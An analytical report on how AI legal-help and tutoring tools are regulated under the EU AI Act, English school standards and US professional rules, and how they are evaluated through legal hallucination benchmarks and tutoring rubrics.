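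The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and Council agreed to one in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, dated 8 July 2026. The new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027. The law firm Cuatrecasas confirms in its note *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that this includes education. AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028.

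Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding duty. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. By then they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. A company preparing to sell an exam grader therefore knows it will have to set accuracy thresholds, but has little official guidance on how high to set them.

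Some systems will have longer to comply. If a provider lawfully put a type of system on the market before the cut-off date, it can keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This works reasonably well for machines whose design rarely changes, but a chatbot's provider may replace the underlying model several times a year. If a replacement counts as a significant change, the grace period could last weeks rather than years.

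### When the provider's terms forbid the use

Providers of general-purpose chatbots often restrict legal and educational uses in their terms. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. A company executive said at the time that ChatGPT's behaviour had not changed, so a tenant could still ask about an eviction and get an answer. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed businesses to offer legal guidance to consumers if a qualified professional reviewed the output and the business disclosed its use of AI.

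The AI Act gives providers another reason to write such terms. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, an article by the news service MLex from before the 2026 amendment, reports that some providers were already excluding high-risk uses. Dessislava Savova of the law firm Clifford Chance suggested that a provider could argue it did not intend a use merely because it failed to prevent it. Regulators might reply, according to the article, that a provider who lists a high-risk use as acceptable has acknowledged it as one of the system's functions.

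Under the European Commission's draft, if a provider presents a general-purpose system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially when they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it. For example, a company can't ban grading in its terms and then run an advertisement that shows a teacher using the system to grade final exams.

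But the Act has a separate category of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and the Commission accepts that misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. So a foreseeable use can count as an intended purpose if the provider leaves it open, but as misuse if the provider clearly forbids it. This distinction is hard to apply to a company that forbids grading everywhere and never advertises it, but can see from its logs that thousands of teachers use the product for grading anyway. The Commission's test is based on how the provider presents the product, and it is unclear how much the provider's knowledge should count.

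Whether a developer's terms can effectively exclude high-risk uses determines who must test the system. A deployer takes on a provider's duties if it changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. It also takes on those duties if it puts its own name on a system that is already high-risk, or substantially modifies one and it remains high-risk. Suppose a school uses a general-purpose chatbot to mark final exams, and the chatbot's terms exclude that use. If the exclusion is effective, the school has changed the purpose and must test the system, document it and manage its risks as if it had built it. If the exclusion fails, the chatbot was high-risk from the start, the developer should have done that work, and the school has only a deployer's duties.

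An effective exclusion also makes it harder for the school to meet its new duties as a provider. The original provider would normally have to give a new provider information and technical access, but the Act releases it from handing over documentation if it clearly specified that nobody should make its system high-risk. The school would then have to give the authorities a technical file on a model whose inner workings it has never seen.

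Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told MLex that these provisions could be a "massive time bomb". An employee who screens job applications with a chatbot, against company policy, might make the employer a provider without any manager knowing, though it isn't settled whether one person's misuse would be enough. A school faces the same problem if a teacher marks exams with a chatbot without telling anyone. Breaching a provider's duties can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

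There is a decent case for letting exclusions count. No company can test a chatbot for every use, and a clear limit lets buyers see which uses the company has evidence for. If exclusions never worked, the maker of any general-purpose chatbot would have to meet the rules for AI that grades exams or assists judges, or leave the market. The case against is that a provider loses almost nothing by excluding a use. It keeps the subscription fee and leaves the testing to a school that probably can't do it. An exclusion deserves more weight if the provider also enforces it, for instance by making the chatbot decline to assign final marks and by closing accounts that sell grading services. Even then, enforcement would be inconsistent, because a request for feedback on an essay can look exactly like a request to grade it.

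### The dispute over purpose

Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, argued that regulating AI by its intended purpose suited an earlier kind of software. EU lawmakers borrowed the concept from product safety law and had in mind statistical tools such as programs that score defendants' risk of reoffending. But GPT-3, released in June 2020, almost a year before the Commission proposed the Act, had no intended purpose. After ChatGPT became popular in late 2022, lawmakers added provisions on general-purpose AI to a text built around end uses, which Boine and Rolnick considered a poor fit. They were writing about the Parliament's draft of June 2023, and the final Act has a fuller chapter on general-purpose models, but it still classifies high-risk systems largely by purpose.

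Wang and colleagues accept much of this diagnosis but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that rules for general-purpose models can rely on little except technical properties, such as a model's size or the computing power behind it, which are easy to measure but are poor indicators of harm. A chatbot that writes children's stories and one that drafts legal documents may run on the same model but need different safeguards. Wang and colleagues recommend that regulators target uses and impacts, and consider everything that contributes to a harm instead of the AI system alone.

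Regulating AI by use works well when an institution chooses the use, because a school that adopts an exam grader can name the exam, the students and the marks that matter. It works badly when a tenant opens a general-purpose chatbot at home for legal help, because the tenant doesn't declare that purpose to anyone. Regulating the model wouldn't solve this, since a model-level test can't cover the eviction law of every place where a tenant might live. No one has a duty to define the tenant's use and test for it. Lawmakers could give that duty to a provider once it has records of heavy use for legal advice, although this would reward companies that avoid checking how people use their models.

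### School products in England

England's Department for Education addresses the kind of tutor that the European Commission leaves out. It published product safety expectations for generative AI in January 2025 and expanded them into product safety standards a year later. The standards apply to companies that supply schools and colleges, and to schools that choose products. They cover areas including content filtering, monitoring, security, privacy, and design and testing. Under the standards, suppliers should test a product with a realistic range of users and uses before release, and again when they introduce a new version or model.

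The 2026 expansion added standards on pupils' cognitive, emotional and social development, on mental health and on manipulation. The development standards say that a product should by default give help in stages and avoid giving complete answers. This addresses students who use AI only to finish their homework, which the EU's high-risk rules hardly cover.

The English standards are guidance, so their effect depends largely on whether schools require suppliers to meet them when buying AI products. They also cover safety much more than learning. A supplier could show that its chatbot blocks violent content, protects pupils' data and offers a hint before each answer without having any evidence that it helps pupils learn algebra.

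### Lawyers, courts and tenants in the United States

American rules on AI in legal work mostly regulate the people who use it. In Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024), the American Bar Association applied its existing model rules of professional conduct to generative AI. Lawyers must understand a tool well enough to use it competently, protect clients' confidences, supervise staff who use it, and check its output before relying on it. The opinion is advisory, and each state sets its own binding rules.

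How much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. The ABA gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarize a large set of contracts. If the lawyer first tests the tool on a smaller batch and finds that the summaries match the originals, the lawyer need not reread every contract. The lawyer is in effect running a small validation study, with a defined task and a sample from the right population. How much the test proves depends on the size of the batch. If the lawyer checks 30 summaries and finds no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence.

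Proposals in California and Texas would make the duty to check court filings more explicit. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) describes a State Bar of California proposal to amend its rule on candour to courts so that lawyers must verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Under the Texas proposal, anyone who signs a filing would represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. In federal civil cases, anyone who signs a filing, with or without a lawyer, already certifies under Rule 11 that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law. A tenant who signs an AI-drafted filing in federal court therefore takes on some of a lawyer's responsibility for checking it, without a lawyer's training or legal database.

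California also requires any court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy on its use. Among other things, the policy must tell staff to take reasonable steps to check the output and correct hallucinated material. The rule covers judges only in tasks outside adjudication, and a separate advisory standard covers their work on cases. So in California the main safeguard for a tool that suggests precedents to a judge is the judge's own care, whereas in the EU the tool would probably be a high-risk product, with duties for its maker.

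A lawyer's duty to verify a tool's output protects clients only from the errors that the lawyer's checks catch. Looking up every case cited in a brief will expose an invented one, but it won't reveal a case that the tool missed and that defeats the argument. And because each lawyer checks privately, the errors they catch don't become public evidence about which tools are reliable.

The oldest legal barrier to AI help for tenants is the ban on practising law without a licence. Definitions vary from state to state, but they commonly allow anyone to publish general legal information and only lawyers to advise on a particular person's situation. A chatbot can give more useful help if it asks a tenant about subsidised housing or a recent complaint to the landlord, but those questions bring it closer to unlicensed practice. Its maker therefore has an incentive to keep the help general. The bans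 also depend on whether the adviser is licensed, not on whether the advice is correct, so a chatbot can break them with a correct answer.

States differ on whether a disclaimer is enough. Texas law has for decades excluded software from its definition of legal practice if the product states clearly and conspicuously that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. New York's Senate Bill 7263, introduced in 2025, would let users claim damages from a company whose chatbot gives a substantive response that would amount to unlicensed practice if it came from a person. The bill covers several professions besides law, and telling users that they are talking to a chatbot would not remove the liability. Companies might respond by testing their legal answers, or by blocking legal questions, which would leave some tenants with no help.

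Advertising law comes closest to requiring companies to test consumer legal software. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to an online legal service that it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer". In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed at the level of a human lawyer. The final order, issued in February 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. The duty to have evidence came from the company's claim, so the maker of a general-purpose chatbot can largely avoid it by not calling the product a lawyer.

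## Tests of legal answers

A company that needed evidence for a claim like DoNotPay's would probably begin by asking its product legal questions and grading the answers. Researchers have done this with general chatbots, commercial research tools and systems they built themselves. The error rates they report range from under 10% to 88%. Better technology explains some of that variation, as do the choice of questions and the definition of an error.

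### Making a test set

A legal test item has a question, a reference answer, the sources a good answer should cite, and a rubric for awarding points. The testing company Vals AI used this format in *VLAIR*, a study of legal research it published in October 2025. Law firms including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss contributed questions typical of private practice, with ideal answers and expected citations. One question was whether California law gives a buyer any remedy, such as cancelling the purchase, when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed broker. The reference answer cited section 25501.5 of the state's Corporations Code, which deals with unlicensed securities dealers.

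Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers. Vals AI removed details that would identify the product, gave each answer to at least two graders and averaged their marks. A third grader checked any score of zero. Blind grading should keep a grader's opinion of ChatGPT out of the score, but it can't hide differences in style, such as the human lawyers' answers being shorter than the AI products' answers.

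Good test questions are hard to write. In the California question, "sponsor" meant a financial sponsor. The lawyers understood this and scored 100%, while the AI products scored between 3% and 80%, in some cases because they interpreted the question as being about real estate. The difference might come from a gap in the products' legal knowledge, or from a question that only makes sense to people in one practice group.

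Reference answers also go out of date. Another item asked how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application for financial assistance. The reference answer listed three, with a note that Colorado's programme would end on 1 July 2025. Vals AI collected the tools' answers that July, when an answer listing only the other two states was arguably correct.

### The early audits

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, asked four general-purpose models about American federal cases. They drew 5,000 published cases at random from each of three levels of court and wrote 14 kinds of question, ranging from which court decided a case to what its central holding was. They defined a hallucination as a response inconsistent with legal facts. On the nine kinds of question whose answers were in existing databases, GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2, the weakest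 of the four, 88%. The researchers did not count refusals to answer as hallucinations, but refusals were rare.

For the other five kinds of question, such as those about a case's central holding, Dahl and colleagues had no database to check answers against. They asked the model each question twice, at a setting that lets its answers vary, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. If they do, at least one must be false, so the researchers treated the share of contradictory pairs as a lower bound on the hallucination rate. This is a lower bound on the share of questions that produce a false answer, but the bound on the share of answers that are false is only half as high. If 40 of 100 questions produce contradictory pairs, at least 40 of the 200 answers are false, or 20%. The true rate could be much higher, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

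The models had to answer from memory, and the random sample included many cases that lawyers seldom look up. Models did better on newer and more prominent cases. The 58% is therefore a poor estimate of how often GPT-4 misled people who asked it for legal advice. One of the easier tasks, judging whether a case existed, also overstated the models' ability. Every case in the main test was real, so a model that always answered yes would have scored perfectly. The models did tend to answer yes, even when the researchers asked separately about invented cases.

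Companies that sell legal databases offered retrieval-augmented generation as a remedy for hallucinations. An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that it cut them "to nearly zero", and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested those products in 2024 with 202 queries. They registered the queries publicly before running them, to show that they had not kept only the ones that went badly. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or date, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. One false-premise query, for example, requested authority that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels.

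Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. They needed this wider definition because a research tool can state the law correctly but cite a source that doesn't support it. They called an answer accurate if it was correct and properly cited, and incomplete if it was a refusal, an irrelevant reply or a correct statement without a citation.

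| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% | about 18% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% | about 25% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | under 23% | 17% | over 60% | over 42% |

The last column is calculated from the published rates. Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product with a smaller library, had a hallucination rate similar to that of Lexis+ AI, but it left most queries without a complete answer. Its complete answers were wrong or miscited about as often as those from Westlaw's tool. A tool can lower its hallucination rate by answering fewer questions. A refusal is much safer for a tenant than a wrong deadline, so the two shouldn't count the same, but a tool that refuses most questions isn't much help.

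Without a database, GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the same queries, according to *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), an article in LLRX, an online journal for law librarians and researchers. Retrieval did help, but the sellers' claims were far too strong. LexisNexis's claim was true only in that its links led to real documents. For example, when asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI returned a real opinion by another judge.

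With 202 queries, the 17% has a margin of sampling error of about five percentage points either way. The mix of queries matters more. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), the university's own account of the audit, describes the queries as challenging and of the kind for which lawyers may most need research. A firm that mainly looks up settled rules would probably see fewer errors. The products have also changed since the audit, so its error rates are out of date, though its definitions remain useful. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution because it seems to cover older versions.

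### Retrieval systems in 2026

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight systems in August for *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* Each system combined one of two search methods with one of four language models: GPT-4, GPT-5, Mixtral-8x7B and a small version of Llama 3. None was a commercial legal product, and newer models were available. The systems answered 149 questions in English about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code.

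The method divides an answer into claims and checks each against evidence. Depending on the system and the body of law, between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or failed to support, and between 5% and 28% contained at least one that it contradicted. However, for GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, 8.3% of answers contained an unsupported or contradicted claim, while 16.6% contained a contradicted one, which is impossible if both figures compare the answers with the same text. Perhaps one uses the retrieved documents and the other the reference answers.

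Whether a test counts answers or claims also affects which system looks best. On the GDPR questions, GPT-5 with keyword search made about 18 claims per answer, and 1.5% of them lacked support. Mixtral with the other search method, which matches by meaning, made about six claims per answer, and 4.7% lacked support. GPT-5's rate of unsupported claims was therefore about a third of Mixtral's, but the share of answers containing at least one was almost the same (20.1% for GPT-5 and 21.5% for Mixtral), because a longer answer has more places to go wrong. A lawyer who will check every claim may prefer the longer answer, but for a tenant who acts on the whole reply, the share of faulty answers is probably the more useful measure.

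Das and colleagues then tried most of the systems on 142 new questions from an outside legal expert. They concluded that the main patterns carried over, and the small Llama model remained weak. But the share of faulty answers from GPT-5 with keyword search, the best system on the original civil code questions, rose from 8.3% to 33.8%, the same as one of the Llama systems. For GPT-4 with the meaning-based search, it fell from 9.5% to 8.5%. A buyer who picked a system based on the first set of questions would have made a bad choice for the second, even though both sets concerned the same code.

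Some of the faults came from questions with false premises, such as how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it doesn't. GPT-5 with keyword search answered all eight false-premise questions in the original GDPR set without a fault, but it had faults in 8 of the expert's 26. The original eight questions were too few to show that a system handles false premises reliably.

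### AI products against lawyers

Vals AI used 200 questions to compare three specialist legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and with lawyers from an American firm. It dropped one question because of an error in it. The lawyers had two weeks and could use any research tool that didn't involve generative AI. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%.

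Each overall score is a weighted average:

overall score = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.4 × authoritativeness + 0.1 × appropriateness

Authoritativeness measures whether an answer cites relevant and valid sources, and appropriateness covers clarity and presentation. ChatGPT scored 80% on accuracy, the same as the average of the legal products, which ranged from 78% to 81%. The legal products averaged six points higher than ChatGPT on authoritativeness, which has a weight of 0.4, so this gave them an overall lead of 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 points.

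Weighting the criteria differently could reverse a ranking. One legal product scored 78% on accuracy, two points below ChatGPT. If it had the average six-point lead on sources and equal marks for presentation, it would rank above ChatGPT unless accuracy had at least three times the weight of sources.

| Weights for accuracy, sources and presentation | The legal product's lead over ChatGPT |
|---|---|
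| 50 / 40 / 10 | 0.4 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 = +1.4 points |
| 70 / 20 / 10 | 0.2 × 6 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.2 points |
| 85 / 5 / 10 | 0.05 × 6 − 0.85 × 2 = −1.4 points |

ChatGPT moves ahead when accuracy is weighted more than three times as heavily as sources. Vals AI's weights make sense for a law firm, where someone will read the cited cases and may have to cite them in court. A tenant who wants to know the deadline for responding to a notice gets little from a well-chosen precedent, so the weights in the bottom row are closer to right for that use. No single ranking suits both, so a study should publish the separate scores, as Vals AI did for accuracy and sources.

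An accuracy score of 80% is also an average of points, not the share of answers that were right. Graders gave each answer 0 to 3 points: 3 for a correct answer with at most minor omissions, 2 for one with small errors, 1 for one whose errors cast doubt on the whole, and 0 for a wrong or missing answer. Two products could both average 80%, or 2.4 points, and be very different to rely on. One might answer four questions in five perfectly and get the rest wrong, while the other might earn 3 points on 40% of questions and 2 on the other 60%, with no wrong answers. Some answers worth 2 points would also count as hallucinations under Magesh and colleagues' definition, so the gap between this 80% and Lexis+ AI's 65% doesn't show that the technology improved by 15 points.

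The distribution of scores also matters when comparing the AI products with lawyers. The lawyers received fewer zeros than the products, and Vals AI thinks they lost marks partly because they write more briefly. On a question about whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofits, the lawyers scored 18% and the products at least 80%, largely because the products explained the exceptions and the lawyers didn't. A short answer might annoy a supervising partner, but when a flatly wrong answer is the worst outcome, as it is for the tenant, the lawyers may have been safer despite their lower average.

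Vals AI reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 150 questions, winning by an average of 31 points where they were ahead and losing by 9 where they were behind. These margins don't fit the overall scores, which put the products 5 to 9 points ahead. Even if the lawyers had won all the remaining questions by 9 points, the products would have led by about 21 points on average. Vals AI must have calculated the margins in some other way, so they are best left out of any argument about how far AI is ahead.

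### The conditions of the Vals AI test

Vals AI gave the products each question as a single prompt, with no follow-up questions or further context, and submitted it at least three times to reduce random variation. It acknowledges that lawyers don't normally do research this way. The single-prompt format could have lowered the products' scores, since a lawyer who got a poor first answer would have tried again. It also removed any reward for asking the user for clarification, because a reply that only asked a sensible question about a missing fact would probably have scored close to zero under the rubric.

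The prompts also specified which law to search, because some of the products have filters for jurisdiction. The California question, for example, came with an instruction to use California primary law. Working out which law governs is often a large part of a legal problem. A tenant in subsidised housing may have rights under federal, state and city rules, and may not know that the federal and city rules exist. Fourteen questions in the study did involve more than one jurisdiction, and average scores on them were 14 points lower, although ChatGPT's did not fall. In two questions the instruction named the wrong jurisdiction by mistake. Vals AI reran one and discarded the other. In the discarded question, three of the four products and the lawyers had noticed the error and answered under the right law, which is encouraging but only a single case.

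The most serious limitation is that Vals AI tests a product only with the vendor's approval and lets vendors withdraw before publication. Several vendors that had signed up for legal research in an earlier round dropped out when it became a separate study. The makers of Lexis+ AI and Westlaw did not take part. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

Letting vendors withdraw can inflate the average score. In an invented example, ten products score 60%, 62% and so on up to 78%, which averages 69%, the same as the lawyers. If every vendor below 69% withdraws, the remaining five products average 74%, and all the published AI products beat the lawyers. There is no evidence that this happened in 2025, and vendors can have other reasons to stay out. But the results cover only four products whose makers were willing to have them published, which is a narrower group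 than "legal AI". Vals AI could keep its vendors' cooperation and still fix most of this problem by letting them correct technical faults before publication, and by reporting how many withdrew and whether they had seen their scores.

### The public defenders' trial

*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of NotebookLM, a Google product that answers from documents its users supply. Experienced public defenders in New Jersey, who represent criminal defendants who can't afford a lawyer, submitted 100 of their own queries. Although NotebookLM had a small set of relevant briefs to work from, 66% of its outputs had issues.

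The main issues were that NotebookLM invented citations or referred to its sources incorrectly, missed the finer points of a legal situation, or gave answers that were incomplete, long-winded or off the subject. The 66% therefore measures dissatisfaction, which is much broader than a hallucination rate, because a defender could mark down an answer that contained no false statement. Without a breakdown, nobody can tell how many of the 66 outputs would have misled a court and how many would only have wasted time. The trial was also exploratory and had no reference answers or comparison tool.

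The test is still strong evidence about that office, because the people who would use the tool chose the questions and judged the answers. They decided that the failure rate was unacceptable. The office instead adopted a search tool that finds relevant passages in about 2,900 of its own past briefs, along with internal documents and public directives, rather than generating answers. Across 194 later queries, defenders judged as relevant 66% of the passages they rated (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence). Defenders can easily skip an irrelevant passage from a genuine brief, whereas they have to catch an invented citation.

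The defenders' queries look little like test questions. One was "803(c)(27)", the number of an evidence rule, and another asked whether tinted windows are legal in New Jersey. A third was "reverse 404b", which refers to a defence lawyer using another person's past acts to clear a client. For that query, the search models returned passages about the ordinary 404(b) rule, which prosecutors use against defendants. When Stammbach and colleagues trained four search models on existing legal test sets, one of them built from bar exam questions, the models got worse at finding what the defenders wanted.

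Reviewers can disagree about whether a passage is relevant to a legal query. An independent reviewer with law school experience rechecked 100 pairs of queries and passages from the researchers' public version of the data. The agreement score was 0.36, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements were over slightly relevant passages that the reviewer accepted and the researchers had rejected. Two teams could therefore report quite different success rates for the same search tool only because they judged relevance differently.

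### Whether the authority supports the claim

Confirming that a cited case exists does not show that it supports an answer as current law. In Magesh and colleagues' audit, Lexis+ AI stated that abortion restrictions must not impose an "undue burden" and linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case on the subject that no court had overturned. But the answer relied on that opinion's description of an older case, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

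Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) argue in *Position* that legal testing should centre on such failures. They propose judging whether an authority a warrants a claim c in a legal context k, written W(c, a, k), where the context includes the court, the date and the stage of the case. The authority warrants the claim if it exists, supports the claim, applies in that context, is current on the relevant date, and has the legal status that the answer gives it. A dissenting opinion can meet the first four conditions but fail the last if the answer presents it as binding law.

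The main example involves a person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A tool says yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, which does set a 30-day limit. But Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who got the wrong answer on day 40 might give up an appeal they could still file. If the opponent had been a private company, the same answer and citation would have been right.

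A well-made answer test would catch that mistake, since its reference answer would be 60 days. Vals AI's rubric also lowers the mark for citing a superseded law or a court without binding authority. The criticism applies more strongly to automated checks that a citation exists and is on topic, and to answers that reach the right result from the wrong source. It also applies when the question leaves out a fact, such as who the opponent was. No single number of days would then be correct, and the best reply would give both limits and ask for the missing fact. Taranukhin and Shwartz would score the handling of that gap separately, and would give no credit for it if the tool stated an unsupported deadline as settled law.

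So far the researchers have shown only that their labels can be applied. They wrote six prompts by hand, with three sample answers to each: one that stated the usual rule and cited a real, relevant source, one that refused or gave a general disclaimer, and one that went only as far as the authority allowed. They labelled the 42 pairs of claims and authorities in those answers. None of the answers came from a real product, so the pilot can't show how often commercial tools cite a genuine source for a claim it doesn't support. Finding out would require running real products on such questions, having lawyers label each claim without seeing one another's labels, and counting how many answers pass the ordinary checks but fail this one. If very few do, the ordinary checks are good enough.

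Grading every claim separately would be expensive. Testing four products on 200 questions produces 800 answers. If each answer contains seven claims, two graders would have to make 11,200 judgements, compared with 1,600 if they graded whole answers. Software can't yet take over the harder checks. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of New York's rules on AI in court filings, summarises a benchmark by Liu and others in which AI systems looked for planted errors in legal briefs. The systems reliably found cases that didn't exist, but not wrong page references or misdescribed holdings. The system that caught the most errors found 83% of them, but it flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. It would be cheaper to have lawyers grade only the claims that could lead someone to lose a right, such as those about deadlines and eligibility rules.

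Williams also observes that current studies record how often tools fail, but not how serious the failures are or how likely a user is to notice them. A test can catch omissions more easily than a lawyer's review can, because the reference answer lists the authorities that should appear. A useful test report would give the number of answers that missed a controlling authority separately from any average score.

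### Questions in a tenant's own words

The questions in all these tests, apart from the defenders', are tidier than most real ones, and even the defenders' questions came from lawyers. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) object that this undermines the common argument that better models will help people who can't afford a lawyer. Someone with legal training has already picked out the relevant facts in a benchmark question, put them in order and removed the rest. The benchmarks therefore measure what Lou and Shin call legal reasoning, but people who represent themselves also need help with the facts, which the paper calls lawyering. This makes a benchmark score an upper bound on how well the model would serve them.

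A test question might ask what defences a tenant has to a notice served two weeks after a complaint to the housing inspector. The tenant might type only that the landlord wants them out by the end of the month, never fixed the heating and has always been rude, leaving out the complaint, which may be the whole defence. Lou and Shin cite a 2022 experiment in which untrained people and lawyers drafted claims from the same facts. The untrained people were worse at reporting the legally relevant details, and retired judges who didn't know who had written each claim rated the untrained people's claims lower overall, with exceptions in both directions.

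Lou and Shin tested how untidy input affects three small OpenAI models, using 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark built from law school exams. In one version, they put a typing error in every second, third or fourth word. In others, they added sentences about beautiful scenery, either around the question or scattered through it. Accuracy generally fell, and the ranking of the three models changed.

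This is weak evidence for a good argument. The models were small and are now old, and a question with an error in every second word is harder to read than almost anything a tenant would send. More importantly, every version included all the facts and four possible answers, so the experiment did not test what happens when the decisive fact is missing. Missing facts are probably the biggest difference between a tenant's question and a lawyer's. Lou and Shin accept that the experiment is far from definitive. They also suggest that better models could widen the gap between people with and without lawyers, based on 2025 research in which training models to reason made them less likely to decline unanswerable questions. That finding may not hold for current models.

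Das and colleagues partly did this by labelling their questions as typical of a legal expert, a civil officer or a citizen. On the civil code, the small Llama model with keyword search had faults in 80% of its answers to citizens' questions and 26% of its answers to experts'. GPT-5 with the same search had faults in 3% of its answers to citizens and 12% of its answers to experts. But the three groups' questions covered different matters, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the subject from that of the person asking. The citizens' questions were also well formed. One asked for the minimum age at which a child's consent to data processing is valid, which is much clearer than the way most people would describe a dispute with their landlord.

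A better test would start from real cases at a legal aid office, each summarized in an anonymized fact sheet with the client's consent. A lawyer would write one question from the sheet, and several people without legal training would each describe the same problem in their own words. The tool would answer every version, and the difference in scores would show how much it depends on having a lawyer write the question. Graders would give credit for asking about a missing fact, and a tester would reply from the fact sheet, giving only what the tool asked for. A tool that asked about complaints to the inspector could then take one into account. The test would still score only the tool's advice, and measuring what tenants do with that advice would require an experiment with people.

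## Tests of teaching behaviour

Comparing a chatbot's answer with a reference answer is a poor test of tutoring, because the best reply may be a question. A student who asks for the solution to 3x + 7 = 22 may learn more from a reply that leaves it out, whereas a tenant who asks for a deadline needs the right date.

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research on tutoring with language models, points out that training a model for correctness tends to produce one that hands over the whole solution. Unlike solving a problem, teaching also requires diagnosing the student's mistakes. If a student turns 3x + 7 = 22 into 3x = 29, the tutor has to work out that they added 7 to the right-hand side instead of subtracting it. *MathTutorBench* (2025), a benchmark for high school maths, found a trade-off between mathematical expertise, understanding of the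 student and teaching skill. It also found weaker results in longer conversations.

Training a model to improve one tutoring ability can damage another. Adak and colleagues report that Dinucu-Jianu and others trained tutoring models on simulated conversations. Rewarding the tutor when students solved problems immediately made it give away more solutions, while stricter teaching rewards led students to solve fewer problems. Sonkar and others found that training a model on tutoring dialogues reduced its factual accuracy and made its reasoning worse, which matters because a tutor that can't solve a problem will sometimes correct a student who was right.

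### One mistake, three replies

Many tutoring tests grade a model's single reply to a student's mistake. *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2025) defines eight dimensions for grading these replies and introduces MRBench, a benchmark that uses them.

Suppose the student writes 3x = 29 and then x = 29/3. A tutor could give the full solution: "You should have subtracted the 7. That gives 3x = 15, so x = 5." It could offer vague encouragement: "Good try! Check your working and have another go." Or it could ask a pointed question: "3x = 29 isn't right yet. What did you do with the 7, and does that undo adding it?" The table shows one reasonable way to mark these replies.

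| Dimension | Full solution | Vague encouragement | Pointed question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the mistake | Yes | To some extent | Yes |
| Locates the mistake | Yes | No | Yes |
| Withholds the answer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gives useful guidance | Yes | No | Yes |
| Makes the next step clear | No | To some extent | Yes |
| Is consistent with the student's earlier replies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
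| Has an acceptable tone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sounds natural | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The label "To some extent" means that a tutor suggests there is a mistake but is unsure. This follows the definition in *GRADE* (2026), a system that automatically grades tutors' replies.

The pointed question gets all eight of the desired marks, the full solution six and the encouragement four. But the ranking depends on how the grader combines the marks. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) adds up four dimensions: identifying the mistake, locating it, giving guidance and making the next step clear. Withholding the answer isn't one of them, so the full solution would score almost as well as the pointed question.

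The benchmark TutorBench uses weights instead. Its experts write separate criteria for each example, worth 5 points if critical and 1 if not, with −5 for serious faults such as revealing the answer when the student should only get a hint. The score for an example is:

score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

For example, a rubric for the algebra mistake might give 5 points for naming the error, 5 for a hint that leads to the next step and 1 for encouragement, and take off 5 for stating that x = 5. The pointed question would score 10/11, or 91%, and the encouragement 1/11, or 9%. The full solution would score (5 − 5)/11, or zero, which moves it from second place to last.

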